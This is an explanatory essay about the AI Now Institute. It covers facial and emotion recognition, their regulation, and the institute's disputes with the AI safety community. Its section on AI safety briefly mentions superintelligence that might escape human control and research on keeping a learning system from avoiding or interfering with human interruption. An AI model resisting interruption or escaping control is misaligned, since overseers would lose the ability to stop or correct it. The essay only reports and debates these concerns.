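In 2018 the ACLU disclosed that the police in Orlando and the sheriff's department in Washington County, Oregon, were using Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The sheriff's officers had an app that compared a face with at least 300,000 mugshots. That July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software falsely matched 28 members.

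Whittaker and colleagues reported that the "error rate" was nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white ones. These figures cannot both be error rates. If they were, the total of 28 false matches would mean that Congress had only about four non-white members. The ACLU had said that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the *false matches*, or about 11 of the 28, but only about 20% of Congress. That gives an error rate of roughly 10% for non-white members and 4% for white ones. The software was therefore about two and a half times as likely to misidentify a non-white member, which is a serious disparity but much smaller than the eightfold one in AI Now's report. With so few cases, two or three matches either way would change the ratio noticeably.

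Amazon replied that an unrepresentative database can skew the results. Whittaker and colleagues answered that few police databases will be representative, given the history of American policing. Amazon also objected that the ACLU had counted any match in which the software reported at least 80% confidence, and said the police should require much more. It said its own test at 99%, against a larger collection of some 850,000 faces, produced no false matches of members of Congress. This is a fair technical point, and it suggests that a careful police force could have avoided many of the errors. But 80% was Amazon's default, and a force could leave it unchanged.

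AI Now joined the ACLU and more than 30 other organisations in calling on Amazon to stop selling the software to government agencies.

### Who builds the systems

AI Now also looked for the source of bias in the workplaces that produce AI. West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), in *Discriminating Systems*, gathered figures on who works there. Women made up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, and men held more than 80% of AI professorships. Black employees were 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% at Facebook and at Microsoft. (The figures for black employees cover whole companies, so they are not a direct measure of AI teams.)

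The usual explanation, known as the "pipeline", is that too few women and black students train in the field for companies to hire. West and colleagues thought that decades of attention to the pipeline had achieved little because it ignored what happens after hiring, such as harassment, unequal pay and poor chances of promotion. Eight of their twelve recommendations dealt with the workplace. They wanted companies to publish pay by race and gender, report harassment claims openly, and tie executives' rewards to hiring and keeping people from under-represented groups.

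Their more ambitious claim was that discrimination at work and discrimination by software are "two versions of the same problem", so nobody can fix one without the other. This is partly plausible, since Uber's facial recognition failed for transgender drivers, and a team with transgender members might have thought to test for that. But West and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not compare the products of more and less diverse teams, so the staffing figures cannot show how much bias a different workforce would remove. A very diverse team that trained a risk score on the same arrest records would still face the same mathematical problem. Unfair treatment at work is reason enough for the recommendations on pay and harassment, whether or not the link holds.

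The last recommendation was for developers to consider whether they should build certain systems at all. West and colleagues had in mind, among others, software that supposedly detected people's sexuality from headshots, criminality from facial features or competence at work from "micro-expressions", fleeting facial movements said to reveal a feeling.

### Reading emotions from faces

Affect recognition is software said to infer emotion, personality or other inner states, usually from the face. HireVue filmed job applicants and used their expressions to help predict who would be a good employee. In The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018), Crawford complained that another company, Faception, claimed it could tell from a face whether someone was a terrorist. The University of St Thomas in Minnesota looked at a system, based on Microsoft's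 tools, that watched students through a webcam and showed the teacher their mood. Whittaker and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had told the students.

AI Now's case against emotion-reading software starts with an assumption behind the software, which AI Now attributed to the psychologist Paul Ekman. Ekman held that people everywhere share a small set of basic emotions, among them anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and that each one shows on the face in much the same way. The software can work only if something like this is true. A scowl caught on camera is a sign of anger only if angry people reliably scowl and other people mostly don't.

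AI Now also argued that the evidence does not support the assumption that facial expressions reliably reveal emotion. In 2018 it relied on earlier work by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. In July 2019 Barrett and four other scientists, who had begun with differing views of emotion, published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of more than 1,000 studies. They focused on Ekman's six emotion categories and examined how consistently each emotion produced its expected expression, how specific that expression was to the emotion, and whether the pattern held across cultures. People scowled when angry more often than chance would explain, but only about 30% of the time on average, and they also scowled when they were not angry.

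A rate of 30% is not a useful clue for judging individuals. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 10 of 100 job applicants are angry and 3 of them scowl, while 9 of the other 90 scowl because they are concentrating. Software that treats every scowl as anger will flag 12 people, be wrong about 9 of them, and miss 7 of the 10 who are angry. A sharper camera would not reduce these errors, because the software already detects every scowl.

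Later experiments mostly supported the review. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the people it tested in northern Tanzania read emotions in faces in a universal way. Barrett was an author of both studies, so they do not independently confirm the review.

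Ekman's side has not conceded. In 2016 he published a survey of 149 emotion researchers, of whom 80% saw compelling evidence for universal signals of emotion in the face or voice. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues responded to the debate in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), arguing that six categories are too crude a test, because people express many more emotions than that and often blend them. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, applied this richer approach to 45,231 videos of people reacting to what they saw, and picked out 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. In 2023 scientists' conclusions about emotional expression were "still debated", according to Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*

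These replies make it hard to maintain that facial expressions are unrelated to feelings. They give less support to the vendors, because a real pattern across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to one nervous applicant, and employers have to judge individual applicants. In 2018 AI Now called affect recognition "debunked pseudoscience", but its 2019 recommendation referred to "contested scientific foundations". Only the 2019 description is accurate, and it is enough to support AI Now's argument.

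AI Now concluded that emotion-reading software should not help decide who gets a job, what insurance costs or how a student is doing. This conclusion also assumes that such important decisions should not rest on a measurement nobody has shown to work, which AI Now hardly had to argue for. Hiring software has a further problem, because even a correct reading of someone's mood in an interview may be a poor guide to how well they would do the job.

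In response, HireVue's spokeswoman told Reuters that the technology had helped many candidates by removing "very significant human bias" from hiring, according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*. The comparison with human interviewers has some merit, because if faces are poor guides to feelings, interviewers who trust their impressions are making the same mistake as the software. But an applicant who meets one bad interviewer may meet a better one elsewhere, whereas a single vendor's error can follow an applicant from employer to employer. The bias of interviewers also does not show that the software measures anything. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, which had added little to what it learned from candidates' words.

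### From regulation to a ban

In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues called for "stringent regulation" of both facial recognition and affect recognition. They wanted national laws with strong oversight and clear limits, and a right for communities to reject either technology. They argued that notifying people about the cameras would not be enough.

A year later, AI Now made separate recommendations for affect recognition and facial recognition. The first recommendation in its *2019 AI Now Report* was that regulators ban affect recognition from important decisions, such as those about hiring, insurance prices, patients' pain and students' performance, and that companies stop deploying it until then. The report also called for a moratorium on facial recognition in sensitive settings, including policing, surveillance, schools and workplaces, until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate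 rules were in place. The moratorium was partly meant to give communities time to decide for themselves whether to accept the technology, with the right to refuse it.

The difference makes sense because facial recognition can often do what its makers claim, so a legislature might reasonably wait and then permit some uses, while it was doubtful that affect recognition could do what its makers claimed. Opinion was also changing quickly. San Francisco had barred its agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Partnership on AI's *About the Paper* describes that year as an apparent turning point for emotion-reading software, with stores, schools and employers trying it and criticism growing.

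More accurate facial recognition would not satisfy AI Now, and might make matters worse, because a system that never confuses two faces is better at tracking people. It is less clear whether accuracy would resolve AI Now's objection to affect recognition. The institute called for a ban because the science was weak, so software that could really read emotions would remove the stated reason. Whittaker and colleagues were also troubled by the idea of an outside judge of what a person "really" feels, and they asked how a student could contest the software's assessment. Accurate emotion-reading software would also be far more intrusive. These arguments about privacy and power would support a ban whatever the science showed, but the 2019 recommendation did not rest on them.

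### The law in 2026

The European Union has come closest to what AI Now wanted. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment, so it would cover software like that which HireVue used to sell.

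The European ban is in some ways narrower than the one AI Now proposed. It applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as the face, voice or way of walking, so an employer may still use software to look for anger in the text of emails. The Act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, which leaves out AI Now's example of assessing patients' pain. The ban does not cover insurance either. There, and in most other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk" and sets conditions such as testing and human oversight. But the ban covers even trivial uses of emotion recognition at work or in school, while AI Now asked for a legal ban only in important decisions.

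The Act also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. It falls short of the moratorium AI Now proposed, because the police may still use the technology for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

The United States has no comparable federal law on either technology. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get consent before collecting faceprints, and has let people sue companies that don't. AI Now recommended in 2019 that other states copy the law and extend it to government. Since 2020, Illinois has also required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews and to get their consent, although an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

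Elsewhere in the country, the main limits have come from the companies, which can reverse them at any time. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's facial recognition in June 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely the next year. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the emotion-reading features of its facial analysis service.

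## Relations with the AI safety community

The AI safety community is concerned about AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. Some members study faults in current software, while others worry mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might escape human control. AI Now's founders thought people talked too much about superintelligence and too little about systems already used in courts and hospitals.

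### The workshop at Carnegie Mellon

The White House treated safety and social effects separately in 2016, holding its workshop on safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June, nine days before the AI Now symposium on social effects. At the workshop, "safety" mostly meant reliability. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the organisers' example of a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 technical experts.

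Superintelligence was a side issue. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, spoke only at a technical workshop the day before, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016). One attendee noted that the audience was amused when a speaker raised the subject. Amodei thought the public paid too much attention to superintelligence and that safety research should begin with current systems. He and several colleagues had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

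In October the White House published its conclusions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how people might control superintelligence, called them "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because officials had recommended research on "longer-term capabilities". But they also concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. None of the other three workshops was about safety, so superintelligence had taken little attention from other subjects at the White House.

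### Crawford's argument and the replies

In June 2016, Crawford wrote in *The New York Times* that warnings from Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines becoming smarter than humans had attracted millions of dollars. Her article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from discrimination by existing software. In October, she and Ryan Calo, a law professor, made a fuller and milder case in *Nature*.

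Crawford claimed that researchers neglect the harm AI already does, that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from that harm, and that the people who worry most about superintelligence have the least to fear from present systems. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

To support the claim of neglect, Crawford and Calo (2016) pointed out that hospitals and courts were using AI without an agreed way to assess its lasting effects on people. In Chicago, the police used software to list the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the list made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to do a "social-systems analysis", which would trace a system's effects on everyone from its conception to its regulation. In Chicago, that would mean asking residents about the policing that produced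 the data, and asking whether the police used similar software to identify officers likely to commit misconduct.

Amodei and his colleagues could reply that they were studying existing technology too. One of Crawford and Calo's examples resembles the accidents that safety researchers study. Software for predicting complications from pneumonia recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so few of them appeared in the records of people who later needed more care, and the software rated them as low-risk. But Amodei and his colleagues treated fairness and privacy as neighbouring subjects and left them largely to others, so their work did not fill the gap that Crawford and Calo had found in research on AI used by courts and police.

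Crawford and Calo also undersold safety research by treating a research problem as a form of compliance. They gave a "red button" for stopping an AI system as an example of a company taking basic steps to avoid scrutiny. The paper they cited for it was theoretical, written by researchers at DeepMind and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which described this line of work as ensuring that a learning system does not avoid or interfere with human interruption.

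There was less evidence for the claim that hypothetical situations distracted from present harms. Crawford and Calo wrote that such situations had "dominated the public debate", which may have been true, but they did not name a researcher or funder who had turned away from present harms as a result. They also called thought experiments "valuable", though not sufficient.

The best reply from the period to doubts about long-term AI safety research was addressed to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, rather than to AI Now. Etzioni had argued that few experts saw superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that one can prepare for a danger without thinking it is close, as people do with climate change. They also noted that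 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks long-term research is pointless, but a scientist who spends a year on superintelligence still can't spend that year on bail software.

Crawford's most personal remark, in a passage reprinted by Boing Boing, was that "the loudest voices" on superintelligence were "affluent white men", while for people who already face bias "the threats are here". Dafoe and Russell's list of people who had pointed to the risk consisted of Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky. It would not have changed her mind, since all four were also white men, but it does show that the worry began with founders of the field and not with technology billionaires. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers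 On AI Risk* collected similar statements from working scientists, such as David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Bostrom had also surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Fewer than a third answered, but more than half of those who did saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

Crawford had a point that a person's wealth may well affect which dangers they notice and pay others to study, though it has no bearing on whether a danger is real. Some people in the safety community also considered inequality. Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute named "persistent inequality" alongside human extinction as a possible result of AI.

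AI Now's founders continued to make this argument. Whittaker complained in 2017 of "a tendency to focus on the distant future", according to the AI Now Institute, and *Artificial intelligence is already here. How will it change your life?* reports that both founders repeated the point on a podcast in 2019. Later critics objected more to the interests of the people making the predictions than to their sheltered lives. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, from 2025, identifies the loudest prophets as the people building the systems.

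### What AI Now meant by safety

Safety, paired with critical infrastructure, was one of AI Now's four research areas, but it received less attention than the others. None of the four recent publications listed in the 2018 report was mainly about safety. Evidence of the institute's views on safety has to come from a few pages of that report about companies that test unfinished products on the public.

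In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that the car had failed to "see" her, that Uber had turned off its automatic emergency braking, and that the safety driver ended up with the blame. Arizona had allowed companies to run driverless cars on public roads without settling who would be liable for a crash. Whittaker and colleagues thought it was no coincidence that Uber and its rival Waymo were testing there.

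They were wrong on one point. Federal crash investigators had reported in May 2018 that the car detected the woman about six seconds before it hit her. They later found that the software never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. This was the kind of technical fault the experts in Pittsburgh had met to discuss. AI Now cared about decisions like those to switch off the car's automatic braking and to test on a public road, and better work on either kind of problem might have saved her.

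Another example was Watson for Oncology, IBM's software for advising doctors on cancer treatment. Hospitals around the world were already trying it when reporters obtained internal documents about it. According to these documents, the software had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments. Whittaker and colleagues blamed the rush to sell it before anyone had properly validated it in the clinic.

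AI Now also included a case in which the software worked as designed, so a safety researcher looking for unintended behaviour would have found none. Pearson, an education company, put psychological messages into its teaching software to see how 9,000 students would respond, and did not tell the students, their parents or their teachers. For AI Now, then, a company could endanger people with working software by experimenting on them without their consent.

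AI Now has since taken more interest in the engineering side. In 2025 it announced a report on the national security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks.

### One safety agency or many

AI Now's first recommendation in 2018 was that governments regulate AI through the agencies that already oversee each field. Whittaker and colleagues argued that a national AI safety body would struggle to acquire the expertise it needed, because health, education, criminal justice and welfare each have their own history, rules and hazards. They cited the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as models. Watson for Oncology supports their view, since judging its advice requires cancer specialists, and medical regulators have long demanded evidence from trials.

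There is also a good case for a general body, which Crawford's co-author Calo had already made. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) proposed a federal agency that would build technical knowledge and advise other agencies, which can lack it. When drivers complained that their Toyotas were accelerating by themselves, the highway safety agency, one of AI Now's two models, had to bring in NASA engineers to examine the electronics.

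Separate agencies also leave gaps. In discussing self-driving cars, Whittaker and colleagues acknowledged that the risks created by people and machines acting together do not fit neatly into any one regulatory category. The problem has grown since 2018, because the same general-purpose model may now advise doctors, teachers and programmers, and a single fault can affect all of them. AI Now's argument counts against putting a central body in charge of everything, but a central body that tested systems and advised other agencies would meet most of these objections, and each agency would still decide what to allow in its own field.

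### The House hearing of June 2019

The best-documented meeting between the two camps was a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 26 June 2019. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists four witnesses: Whittaker; Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco; Joy Buolamwini, who had tested commercial facial recognition for bias; and Georgia Tourassi, who applied AI to cancer data at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

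Clark's opening statement could almost have come from AI Now. He discussed voice recognition that fails on strong accents and facial recognition that fails on darker skin, and he attributed such faults partly to the narrow backgrounds of the people who build the systems. He did not mention superintelligence. He described one purely technical weakness, in which adding an elephant to a picture of a room made software misidentify other things in it, but he expected technical problems to be easier to solve than the questions of who uses AI and whom they use it to "help or surveil".

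Clark and Whittaker both recommended algorithmic impact assessments, though they meant somewhat different things. Whittaker wanted Congress to require companies and public bodies to complete them before acquiring or using a system. She also repeated AI Now's 2018 demands on trade secrecy and whistleblowers, and wanted companies to tell the public when AI was involved in decisions about consumers. Clark wanted the government to bring universities and companies together to develop assessments and other tests. He suggested that a federal agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly test systems and publicly report whom the systems were failing. He also asked for more funding for interdisciplinary research.

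Clark's plan would have produced better information, while Whittaker's would also have given people outside the companies some power to use it. Regular testing would not resolve AI Now's objection, which Whittaker repeated to the committee, that an accurate system can still do harm.

Their agreement should not be given much weight, since the committee had called the hearing to discuss "societal and ethical implications" and a witness from any laboratory would have chosen examples to suit. Clark's idea of government testing made progress in 2023, when the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. This was the sort of national body that AI Now had doubted in 2018, although it tested models and did not regulate them.

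### Shared partners and staff

DeepMind, which had its own safety researchers, was the institute's closest link to the safety community. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman talked about healthcare at the 2016 symposium, according to Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America*. DeepMind later helped fund AI Now. It set up an ethics unit in October 2017, and *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) praised Crawford and Calo's work as groundbreaking. The unit planned to work with AI Now, and its unpaid fellows included Bostrom, whose warnings Crawford had called a distraction in 2016.

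AI Now also belonged to the industry-founded Partnership on AI. The Partnership's undated list of partners includes OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute joined in May 2017, and eBay's *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*, from that month, does not name AI Now among the partners. With more than 100 members, from UNICEF to Sony, the Partnership could include both AI Now and the AI safety community without their ever working together.

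At least one person worked both at AI Now and in the AI safety community. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Gretchen Krueger*, Krueger was a research assistant on AI Now's 2018 report and later did policy research at OpenAI. She resigned in 2024, and her public explanation, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Another OpenAI Researcher Quits, Issuing Cryptic Warning* (2024), called for better accountability, transparency and "mitigations for impacts on inequality", which had been AI Now's concerns when she worked there.

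There is little record of cooperation between AI Now and the AI safety community. AI Now's 2018 report names its partners in recent projects and workshops, including civil rights groups and a German foundation's academy, but no safety organisation. There is also no evidence of how often the two groups talked in private.

### Attempts to bring the two sides together

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who ran neighbouring Cambridge centres on the future of intelligence and on existential risk, called the split a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that the two sets of problems are connected and that the connections deserve more attention. The rules people make for today's facial recognition, for instance, may shape how they govern much more powerful systems. Some researchers have addressed both. *Can Humanity Survive AI* cites Sam Bowman, who has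 worked on reducing algorithmic bias and has also called for more people to work on safety.

The distraction claim went largely untested until 2025, when Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in any case.

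That counts against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. But Crawford and Calo had written about researchers, and Crawford had also complained about money, and a foundation cannot spend the same grant on two different projects. The participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, years after the period in question, so their answers cannot show how a decade of such headlines affected editors, funders or legislators.

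Studies of research papers address Crawford and Calo's concern more directly. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), reviewed the safety literature and found much work on practical problems with current systems. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields. The fields are clearly separate, but specialists usually write with other specialists, and the separation does not show that one field took money or talent from the other. The sample also starts after 2019 and leaves out policy reports and legal work, which made up most of AI Now's publications.

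Testing the claim for 2016 to 2019 would require grant records, newspaper coverage and legislative calendars. The House science committee's calendar offers a small piece of evidence. In June 2018 the committee held a hearing on AI with human-like general abilities. The witness list in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman but no one from AI Now. Exactly a year later, the committee invited Whittaker to talk about present harms. Interest in the distant future had not kept it from that subject for long, but control of the House had passed from Republicans to Democrats in between, which may better explain the change.
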